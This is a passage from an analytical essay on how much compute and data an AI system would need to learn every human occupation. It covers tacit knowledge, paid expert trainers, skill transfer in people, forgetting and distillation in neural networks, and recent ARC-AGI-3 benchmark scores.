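The result also depends on the order in which AI learns occupations. The calculation assumes it learns the quickest ones first, but most of those are physical, and AI has made more progress on desk work. If the first 200 occupations each took four years to learn, the starting point would rise to 6.8e24 FLOP and the gap would shrink to about 0.6 OOMs, the same as if every occupation took equal compute to learn.

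### Experience that can't be sped up

People who expect a narrow gap can reply that a company has to give a machine this long training only once, because it can copy the result. If each copy of the base learner studies a single occupation, four years of training makes the largest run only about 3 percent bigger than the base. The machine can also run faster than a brain. On hardware performing 1e17 FLOP per second, a hundred times the median estimate for a person, the 8,000 hours of study in those four years would take about 80 hours.

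Copying and speed help only if the experience is available to learn from. A machine can read textbooks and practise in a simulator as fast as its hardware allows, but it has to wait as long as a person does to see how a patient recovers. A surgeon may wait ten or fifteen years to learn whether an artificial joint has lasted. It takes a builder a few winters to find out whether a roof detail keeps water out, and a chief executive may wait years to see whether a strategy has worked.

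Running many copies of an AI system can partly overcome this limit. A thousand systems observing in a thousand hospitals could see more operations in a week than a resident sees in five years, if the hospitals allowed it and the systems pooled what they learned. This helps when the experience consists of many short, separate cases, but not when a single case lasts for years, because a thousand copies that each follow a patient for one year still haven't seen what happens in the tenth year.

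Delays like these don't add to the compute gap, since waiting takes hardly any FLOP. But they make the calendar time longer than dividing the gap by the growth of compute would suggest, and more chips won't shorten them. Hospitals have decades of records on patients whose outcomes are known, so a machine wouldn't have to wait for those outcomes again, though it would have to wait for the results of any new operation.

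For existing jobs, the delay may also be shorter than it looks. A newly qualified surgeon hasn't seen how her operations turn out after fifteen years, so she relies on what earlier surgeons found out and taught her. A machine could start from the same knowledge, as long as those surgeons put it into a form the machine can learn from.

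## Whether tacit knowledge can be taught to a machine

Experienced surgeons and plumbers have never written down much of what they know, and perhaps they couldn't. If they couldn't, a machine that is excellent at learning in general might still fail to become a competent plumber, because nobody could give it the material to learn from.

### What Polanyi meant

This objection usually starts from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how they do it. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit.

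In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. He uses the example of a cyclist who knows how to ride but can't say how he keeps his balance. While the cyclist watches the road, he relies on many small sensations and movements that he isn't attending to. Polanyi argued that such a detail loses its meaning when people focus wholly on it, much as a pianist may stumble if she starts watching her fingers. An expert can therefore lose his grasp of a skill by trying to describe it.

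Even a correct description may not help a learner. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall, and that for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of their curve is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when skilled people try to learn from written instructions. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories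 that had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the twelve main transfers of know-how that Collins traced, four involved someone going to work at another laboratory. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, which led to more visits and calls. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser. One group outside his sample made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

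Secrecy explains some of these failures. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". In other cases the builders themselves didn't know what mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, but a second filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

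In a later interview with Physics Today, Collins described a detail that a circuit diagram doesn't show. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a big capacitor on a metal frame, close to the top electrode. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put this heavy part on the bench, but then the wire to the electrode would be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser from working.

This is good evidence that instructions can omit something essential without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that nobody could write the missing part down, because one sentence about the wire would have been enough. The device was also new, and Collins thought it an unusually suitable case for his argument. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning its authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes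 from graphite instead of aluminium.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge according to why people leave it unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they are keeping a secret, don't realise what a learner is missing or haven't noticed what they do. The length of the wire is an example. Only a lack of records keeps a machine from learning such knowledge, and it might recover it better than people can. With videos of fifty laboratories, a machine could compare the lasers that worked with those that didn't, while few physicists could visit that many.

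Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins points out that if gravity were weak enough, a bicycle would fall so slowly that a rider could follow Polanyi's rule for balancing. People think too slowly to use the rule on Earth, but a computer that can recalculate the curve hundreds of times a second is fast enough. Other bodily skills, such as a baker's feel for dough, depend on having something like a hand. The effective FLOP gap still includes the judgement behind these skills, such as a plumber's sense that a thread is about to strip. To learn that judgement, a machine needs a body with touch sensors, or recordings from one, and no existing collection of touch recordings is comparable to the text on the internet.

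Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it in traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means, which differs from city to city. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins locates this collective knowledge in society and describes individuals as parasites that feed on it. Collins thinks it lets people interpret social situations in a way that machines can't. In this case, a machine lacks membership of the group. Better records would help only partly, because customs keep changing.

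Collins concluded from this, in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, that no computer would be fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models have since become fluent by training on what people write. Such training has evidently substituted for being embedded in society far more than he expected. It may teach a model less about the customs of a single workplace, since people rarely write down things like which manager wants to hear bad news first.

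### From written rules to examples

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. He reasoned that a programmer has to specify every step, so computers replaced people mainly in work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. Managers and professionals kept their jobs because they use judgement, and cleaners and cooks kept theirs because they constantly adapt to their surroundings. Employment grew in well-paid and badly paid work and shrank in jobs with middling pay.

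This explanation applies only to machines that need rules. In the same paper, Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to solve the problem by building machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules people follow without understanding them. He thought the remaining challenges were "immense". He also quoted Polanyi's remark that schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and nobody had to write down everything a good driver knows, because the systems learned much of it from recorded and simulated driving.

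Autor now uses the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge to explain how AI differs from traditional computing, in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026). But in a 2025 article for The Atlantic, quoted in *Does AI Replace the Expert?*, he and James Manyika of Google listed tacit knowledge among the things that experts often have and the models of the time lacked. He doesn't treat tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier. The scenarios in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

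### Compute, data and access

The objection about tacit knowledge could mean that tacit skills take a lot of compute to learn, that suitable data doesn't exist yet, or that developers can't get access to the places where people use the skills. Only the first would directly widen the effective FLOP gap. If a hospital refuses to let an AI company film its operations, a system that could have learned surgery from the films won't learn it, however much compute the company has. The refusal delays automation but doesn't change how much compute it requires.

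Developers can use compute to make up for some missing data, by generating artificial examples or letting a system practise in a simulator, so a shortage of data can indirectly widen the compute gap. But a simulator contains only what its makers knew to include. A simulated laser based on the circuit diagram would leave out the length of the wire, so a machine could practise on it indefinitely without learning how to build a laser that works.

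The need for data and access could therefore delay full automation by years without making the gap close to Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude. Tacit knowledge would widen the gap that much only if it took far more compute to learn than other knowledge, even with good examples. Nothing in Polanyi or in the laser study suggests that it does, and Polanyi's cyclist probably learned to ride in a few afternoons, though he can't explain how he does it.

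### Paying experts and recording them

AI companies now pay professionals to supply the missing material. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing New York Times figures, reports that Mercor, which recruits these professionals, pays more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That averages about $130 each, so most of them probably work only a few hours a day. Rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys up to $400 an hour, while a copywriter in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) answered an advertisement for work starting at $45.

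On the copywriter's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours. AI companies want these lists because most work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good.

To write such a list, professionals must say what they know, and Polanyi argued that they can do this only in part. A lawyer can list the features of a good brief and leave out something she would recognise at once. Ratings avoid this problem because she can choose which of two briefs she prefers without explaining why, and a model can learn from thousands of such choices. But people often base their ratings on what they can judge quickly. 凤凰网 reports that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too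 unreliable for much real work.

By a rough calculation, paying professionals to teach a machine would cost more than the compute. For a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, two years of occupational training in each of 1,000 occupations came to about $40 million of compute. If a professional also taught the machine one to one for all 4,000 hours of each course, the teaching would cost $180 million at $45 an hour, or $1.6 billion at $400 an hour, which is forty times as much as the compute. Mercor's contractors would earn nearly $1.6 billion in a year at the July rate. If the machine needed a hundred times as much experience as a person, the compute would cost $4 billion and the teaching between $18 billion and $160 billion, so poor learning efficiency would be a problem mainly because of the teachers' pay.

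Recording people at work is cheaper and doesn't require them to explain anything. Roytburg (2026) reported in April that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the purpose was to build AI agents that could do work tasks on their own.

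Meta paused the programme on 22 June after finding that anyone at the company could read sensitive data about the staff, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended after worker protests as well as the leak. Recordings of this kind are also incomplete. They show that an employee opened and closed a file, but not what she noticed in it or whom she asked about it over lunch.

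Some companies also build artificial workplaces like those Patel described. Mercor has bought Deeptune, which makes simulated versions of office software such as Slack and Salesforce. *Human Resources Director* describes pairs of people playing clients and employees to recreate what happens inside an investment bank. Mercor (2026) warns that the same job has completely different requirements at different companies. Mercor sells the expertise, so it has an interest in saying this, but Patel made the same point about laboratories.

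### Young workers and codified knowledge

AI can train directly on what economists call codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI replaces this knowledge more readily than it replaces experience. If that is right, new graduates would suffer first, because they have plenty of codified knowledge but little experience.

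Their evidence comes from the payroll records of several million American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

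Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring each occupation for codified knowledge, based mainly on the schooling it required, and for tacit knowledge, based mainly on the work experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

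Education could instead explain the decline in young people's employment in the exposed occupations. These occupations employ many graduates, and today's young graduates were students during the pandemic. Employers may be hiring fewer of them because their education suffered, or because demand for graduates fell for some other reason. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. The link with codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant, though the link between tacit knowledge and senior employment remained. But people acquire codified knowledge through schooling, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect it is meant to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range and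 don't claim that AI caused the decline.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Leaving a junior post empty is easier than sacking a senior colleague, so young workers might have suffered first even if AI were equally good at both kinds of knowledge. The tacit-knowledge explanation is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it. They also cover only what firms have done with the AI available so far, not how much compute a machine would need to learn from experience.

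### Learning among colleagues

People get tacit knowledge from practice rather than from books. Apprentices, for example, work beside someone who has it, make mistakes and accept correction. The human case therefore shows that an ordinary learner can acquire tacit skills if it can take part in the work, but not that any learner, human or machine, could acquire them from records alone.

The objection is strongest against a system that developers train on records and then deploy without further training. It is much weaker against one that can join a team, do small jobs, ask questions and keep what it learns, though that last ability requires the continual learning that Patel thinks is missing. Joining a team is easiest in offices where colleagues communicate mostly through messages and shared documents, because an AI can read nearly everything they read. On a building site or a hospital ward,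 it would miss most of what an apprentice sees and feels.

Collins's experience is some evidence of how much a learner can pick up from conversation alone. He spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their research. In a test that Nature reported in 2006, he answered technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who judged the answers couldn't tell his from a real physicist's. The conversations had taught him to discuss the work like an insider, but not to build a detector.

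Copying a trained AI would also copy its tacit knowledge. Knowledge of how to build a laser spread through people who had built one, because they couldn't put all of it into words. Developers, however, can copy an AI's parameters even if no one can explain what those parameters mean.

People learn tacit skills from experienced colleagues, and automation could reduce the number of those colleagues. In Ide's (2025) model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, automating entry-level work raises productivity immediately, but young workers acquire fewer tacit skills, which can slow long-run growth. A reply to Autor in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a similar worry about senior scientists, doctors and judges, whose judgement develops through years of difficult work. If firms stop training juniors before machines have learned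 the trade, the last experts may retire without passing on what they know. Extra compute couldn't recover that knowledge directly, so people or machines would have to rediscover it through practice.

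## Whether one learner can hold many occupations

An apprentice can pick up the tacit side of a trade, but usually learns only one trade. The ability to learn any job doesn't imply the ability to retain the skills of every job at once. A machine with the skills of 1,000 occupations in a single set of parameters would have a range that no person has come close to.

People might learn only one or two occupations because they run out of time, because a brain can store only so much, or because new skills damage old ones. The first limit wouldn't apply to machines, but the other two might.

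Lack of time is enough to explain why nobody masters a hundred trades. A 45-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 90,000 hours. At 4,000 hours per occupation, the figure in the equal-cost calculation, someone who did nothing but train and never forgot anything could learn 22 occupations. Learning a hundred would take 200 years. Careers are therefore far too short to show whether a brain has room for that many.

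### Memory in London taxi drivers

Some evidence on the other two limits comes from people who learn one unusually demanding job. To get a licence, a London taxi driver must memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three or four years. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed 79 male trainees and 31 men who weren't training. They tested the men's memory and scanned their brains at the start, then invited them back three to four years later.

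Of the trainees, 41 qualified and 38 didn't. The men who later qualified started out no different from the others in intelligence, memory or brain structure, and their average verbal IQ was just under 100. The 39 who qualified and came back had trained for about as many months as the 20 who came back without qualifying, but for 35 hours a week instead of 17, or roughly 5,800 hours in total instead of 2,600. Hours of study therefore seem to explain much of the high failure rate, though Woollett and Maguire suggest that some men may also have been born with brains that adapt more easily.

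Only the men who qualified had gained grey matter in the posterior hippocampus, the rear part of a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. They had also become worse than the control group at remembering a complicated figure thirty minutes after copying it. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, an earlier comparison by the same researchers, found that licensed drivers also remembered fewer pairs of words. The front of the hippocampus was smaller in drivers than in other men, and smallest in those who had driven longest. Retired drivers show the opposite pattern, so these effects may fade once a driver stops using the map in his head.

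This is the best human evidence that learning a large body of job knowledge can weaken other memory. But redrawing a figure isn't an occupation, and nobody checked whether the drivers had become worse at jobs they had done before. Most of the other memory tests showed no decline. The study suggests that the brain makes some trade-offs, but it doesn't show that learning a second or third occupation would make someone lose the first.

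### How far skills carry over

One learner could hold many occupations more easily if each skill helped with the next. Psychologists call this near transfer when the skills are closely related, like algebra and geometry, and far transfer when they are only loosely related, like algebra and Chinese. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of whether chess, music or memory exercises improve children's thinking and schoolwork. The average benefits were small to moderate, and they were smaller in better experiments.

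*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports a larger analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. It found near transfer, but far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations, a very small effect. Far transfer fell to 0.00 when the analysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and included only studies where the comparison group also did some activity.

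These programmes were fairly short, and most aimed to raise general ability. Their results suggest that someone who has learned chess and the violin won't learn plumbing any faster. This is consistent with reading and arithmetic helping in most jobs, because those jobs use them directly. The results fit the calculation in which a learner's thousandth occupation takes as much training as its first. They fit less well with Ngo's hope that practice on unrelated tasks will build general skills, unless machines differ from people in this respect or such skills form only early in life.

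Occupations are often closer to each other than chess is to plumbing. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured the distance between German occupations by surveying 30,000 employees at each of four points in time about the tasks they did. By this measure, a baker is close to a cook, while the longest move is from banker to unskilled construction worker. In a simple version of their model, each occupation is a mixture of analytical and manual tasks, and

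share of skill that carries over = 1 − difference in the analytical share of the two jobs

Someone who moves from a job that is 75 percent analytical to one that is 50 percent analytical keeps 75 percent of the acquired skill.

They then followed the careers of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. Workers who changed occupations mostly moved to similar ones, and their moves became smaller as they gained experience. Displaced workers who found a job with similar tasks lost 12 percent of their wages, while those who had to move to a very different occupation lost almost three times as much. In the published version, *How general is human capital?* (2010), skills tied to particular kinds of task account for up to 52 percent of wage growth. Wages aren't a direct measure of skill, since a worker who takes a very different job may also have had little bargaining power. Still, the pattern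 suggests that occupations form families, and that a learner who knows one occupation can learn others in the same family with less training.

A discount like this lowers the total training compute but barely changes the compute gap, because it applies to the first 200 occupations as well as the other 800. The discount would widen the gap if the first 200 all belonged to a few closely related families and the rest had little in common with any other occupation.

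### Why people specialise

Even people who could learn several trades usually gain more by sticking to one. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy explain this with a team that divides its work among *n* members. Each member does a smaller share of the tasks, so has more time to study and practise each one. Output per person is

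A × n^θ − coordination costs

where A reflects general knowledge and θ reflects how much extra study improves skill. If θ is 0.5, a team of four produces twice as much per person as someone working alone, before subtracting the cost of coordination. Larger teams have to spend more on communication, supervision and sorting out conflicts. The best size is the one at which adding another specialist would cost as much in coordination as it gained in skill.

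Becker and Murphy thought coordination costs limited specialisation more often than a shortage of customers did. A large city has many doctors in the same narrow speciality, so they would have enough patients to specialise further. Becker and Murphy also argued that the benefit of specialising grows with general knowledge.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that specialisation deepens over time because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new, so inventors have to study longer or choose narrower fields. In American patent records, he found that inventors were getting older at their first patent, becoming less likely to change fields and working in larger teams.

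Both explanations depend on the fact that each person has to learn everything from scratch in a limited lifetime. A developer can copy a trained machine in minutes, which removes most of the reason for dividing up the work, but the coordination costs remain. If one model could hold every skill without losing any, Becker and Murphy's reasoning would favour a single generalist. The case for a generalist therefore depends heavily on how much skills interfere with each other in a neural network.

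### How a neural network forgets

A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of parameters. At each training step, software measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, using the gradient, which shows how the error varies with each parameter. If all the examples are about plumbing, the measured error doesn't include mistakes in accounting. After many thousands of steps, the parameters may work well for plumbing but badly for accounting.

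A neural network can lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then taught it to add two. Within a few rounds of training on adding two, it had lost most of its ability to add one. People also confuse new facts with old ones, but practising adding two rarely makes them forget how to add one.

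Developers can reduce the problem by training on several fields at once. Each field then has its own gradient. A step that helps one field also helps another if their gradients point the same way, and harms it if they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are at right angles, the fields look unrelated, and one might expect training on one not to harm the other.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) show in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* that right angles aren't enough. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, on coding, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. The table gives the model's scores after each stage.

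| Test | After coding | After maths | After questions | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Maths | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Questions | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

Only the maths score fell sharply, losing almost nine points, more than the maths training stage had added. Yet throughout joint training on all four fields, the gradients for maths and question answering stayed close to right angles to each other.

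The explanation is partly geometric. To a good approximation, the harm that later training does to an earlier skill is

harm ≈ slope × step + ½ × curvature × step²

where the slope and the curvature describe how the earlier skill's error changes as the parameters move. Once maths training has finished, the slope is close to zero, so gradients reveal very little. The curvature can still be large in some directions. Suppose it is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of 0.1 then adds 0.5 to the error in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. The same small change does a hundred times as much damage if it happens to fall in a sensitive direction.

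Ding and colleagues also found that training in different fields mostly changed different neurons, the small units that make up the network. But maths and question answering used many of the same neurons. Of the neurons in the most active tenth for either field, about half were in the most active tenth for both. Creative writing shared far fewer with the other fields. A change made for question answering could therefore disrupt maths without altering the neurons that maths training had changed most.

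A short refresher course in maths at the end repaired the damage, raising the score from 57.7 to 66.0 with little loss elsewhere. Restoring the skill took much less training than learning it, so it had evidently been disrupted rather than erased. High curvature helps with this kind of repair because it gives training a strong push back towards the right values.

### Training one model in several fields

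Interference may be slight when developers mix the fields from the start. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 problems in each of six fields, including maths, coding, science and reading tables. They trained some models on a single field and others on all 18,000 problems. In each field, the models trained on the mixture did about as well as the model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better.

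Some skills also transferred further than the studies of people would suggest. Maths, coding and science improved when a model trained on other fields, though logic puzzles and tables needed their own training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned a lot of maths and coding from text, and that almost any practice helped bring it out. If so, most of the improvement came from a shared base of earlier learning, as we would expect for well-documented occupations if learning more of them takes little extra compute.

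Training order matters more when fields come one after another. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used another small Qwen3 model and 5,000 problems per field.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each field | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
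| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The mixed model had a higher average than the three specialists. The worst training order averaged 56 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best. Forgetting can't explain the whole gap, because logic came last in the worst order and still scored only 63.8 percent. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn.

Other experiments found more interference from mixing. After joint training, Ding and colleagues' model scored lower in maths than a maths specialist did. *RM-OPD* (2026), which trained models to judge other models' answers, found that mixed reinforcement learning damaged existing abilities as coding and then safety were added to maths. It is also hard to predict which combinations will interfere. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), the gradients of two fields pointed in broadly the same direction in nine of 16 trials,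 but even then a training step for one field could substantially harm the other.

These experiments cover only three to six fields, far short of 1,000 occupations. Most of the fields have answers that a computer can check, and the models are far smaller than the leading ones. Cheng and colleagues warn that interference might grow with the number of fields. Mixing also requires having all the material at the start. A system that learns on the job must learn in whatever order the work arrives, so it is more prone to forgetting than one whose developers can shuffle the material in advance.

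### A firm made of copies

Giving each occupation its own copy of the base learner avoids interference, and the copies could work together as employees do. If they were planning a hospital, for example, one copy could specialise in structural engineering, another in ventilation and a third in infection control. Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialised AI is compatible with this arrangement, as long as a general learner can produce the specialists.

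Such a firm would still have to coordinate its work. The structural engineer has to notice that moving a wall affects the air supply, know whom to ask and understand the answer. Copies can coordinate more easily than human colleagues in some ways, because they share the same background knowledge and can send each other complete records of their work in seconds. They also have no careers to protect, unless their training gives them something similar. But reading those records takes compute every time, and a single model with both skills wouldn't need to exchange messages.

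Several AI companies now train specialist models separately and then merge them, so they evidently consider a single combined model worth the extra work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in fields such as maths and coding, then taught one model to imitate them all. This method replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version.

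The method, on-policy distillation, resembles the self-distillation that Patel described, except that the teachers are separate specialists. The student model attempts a task, and training moves its predictions for each word of the attempt towards those of a specialist in that field. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, explains that the student has to make the attempt itself because a student that only reads its teachers' answers never learns to recover from its own mistakes. The Solar team aimed only to match the specialists, and deliberately gave up a reward that might have let the student surpass them.

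Merging specialists into one model has its own difficulties. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), five specialists trained from the same base model each did best in their own field and lagged in the others, so the student model had to learn something different from each of these teachers. The developers first combined the specialists' parameters directly to give the student a better starting point. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that some fields can dominate the merged training, for example because their answers are longer or because the student starts further behind the teacher.

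A merged model can also have every separate skill and still be poor at combining them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, merged pairs of skills into student models and tested them on tasks that needed both. The students scored 18 to 24 percent below the best teacher on those tasks. One student had improved at coding and at handling long documents, but it worked with a long body of code only about as well as before the training.

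Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness on problems harder than those used for merging. Student models taught by maths specialists almost matched their teachers on familiar problems but scored below the original model on harder ones. A stronger teacher and broader training material together removed that loss. Their results suggest that a job spanning two fields may need its own training, even for a model already competent in both.

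### What specialists and generalists do to the gap

If each copy sticks to one occupation, the earlier result still holds, and the largest training run is barely bigger than the base. Coordinating the copies adds to the compute needed to run the system, which the effective FLOP gap doesn't include.

A single model with all 1,000 occupations would need room to store them. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people add about two bits a second to their long-term memory. At that rate, two years of occupational training adds about 29 million bits, and 1,000 occupations add 29 billion. In 2024 the AI researchers Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so all the occupations would fit in roughly 15 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion. Practical skills may take far more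 room than facts, but the occupations would fit in that model even if they needed a hundred times as many parameters.

A model can also store more without using proportionally more compute. The same DeepSeek model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one word. If a generalist had to do ten times as much arithmetic per example as the specialists, its training would take 1.5e26 FLOP, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude more than the 3.9e24 FLOP for the first 200 occupations. Without the tenfold increase, the gap is 0.6 orders of magnitude.

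Forgetting could also widen the gap. Suppose one model learns the occupations in turn and, to avoid forgetting, has to repeat 1 percent of the original training for every occupation it already knows each time it adds one. By the 200th occupation, this repeated training has used as much compute in total as learning 199 occupations, and by the 1,000th, as much as learning 4,995.

start point: 1e24 + (200 + 199) × 1.44e22 ≈ 6.7e24 FLOP

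end point: 1e24 + (1,000 + 4,995) × 1.44e22 ≈ 8.7e25 FLOP

The gap is now a factor of 13, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, which is above the earlier limit of five. The compute needed for revision grows with the square of the number of occupations, so five times as many occupations can take up to 25 times as much compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. A less wasteful schedule would revise everything once at the end, as Ding and colleagues' model did with maths. If that worked here, revision would use only as much compute as learning ten more occupations.

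Developers would choose a generalist only if it was worth the extra compute, since they could always use separate specialist models instead. Automating all existing work doesn't require a model that knows every trade, because people already do all of that work and none of them knows more than a few trades. A chief executive needs some law and some accounting, but not enough to practise either, and a copy of a model trained for that job could learn the same mixture.

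## How well current AI systems learn unfamiliar work

Giving each occupation its own copy of a base learner works only if the copy can learn the job. Researchers have begun to measure how quickly AI systems learn unfamiliar things, how much compute developers spend teaching them after general training, and how much their abilities vary across occupations. These measurements go out of date quickly. On the best-known test of learning, leading models scored under 1 percent in March 2026, and one reached 100 percent in November.

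### Games without instructions

That test, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small video games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to the general learner that the argument from human learning depends on.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes gets through the first, and the later ones combine rules the player has already discovered. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that each game was new. If a single program could solve two games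 and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula:

level credit = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

game score = sum of (level number × level credit) / sum of level numbers

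The score also can't exceed the share of levels completed, with each level weighted by its number so that later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. One that finishes only the first level, in as many actions as people take, scores 1/21, or about 5 percent. An average under 1 percent therefore means a system usually failed even the opening levels or took far more actions than people to finish them.

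The formula counts moves in the game but not any reasoning between them. It measures sample efficiency, which is how much experience a learner needs, rather than how much computation the learner uses.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 were still below 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation analysed 160 of their games. By July, the best score was 7.78 percent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a very large jump in September. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) described the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the first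 model to reach 100 percent. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
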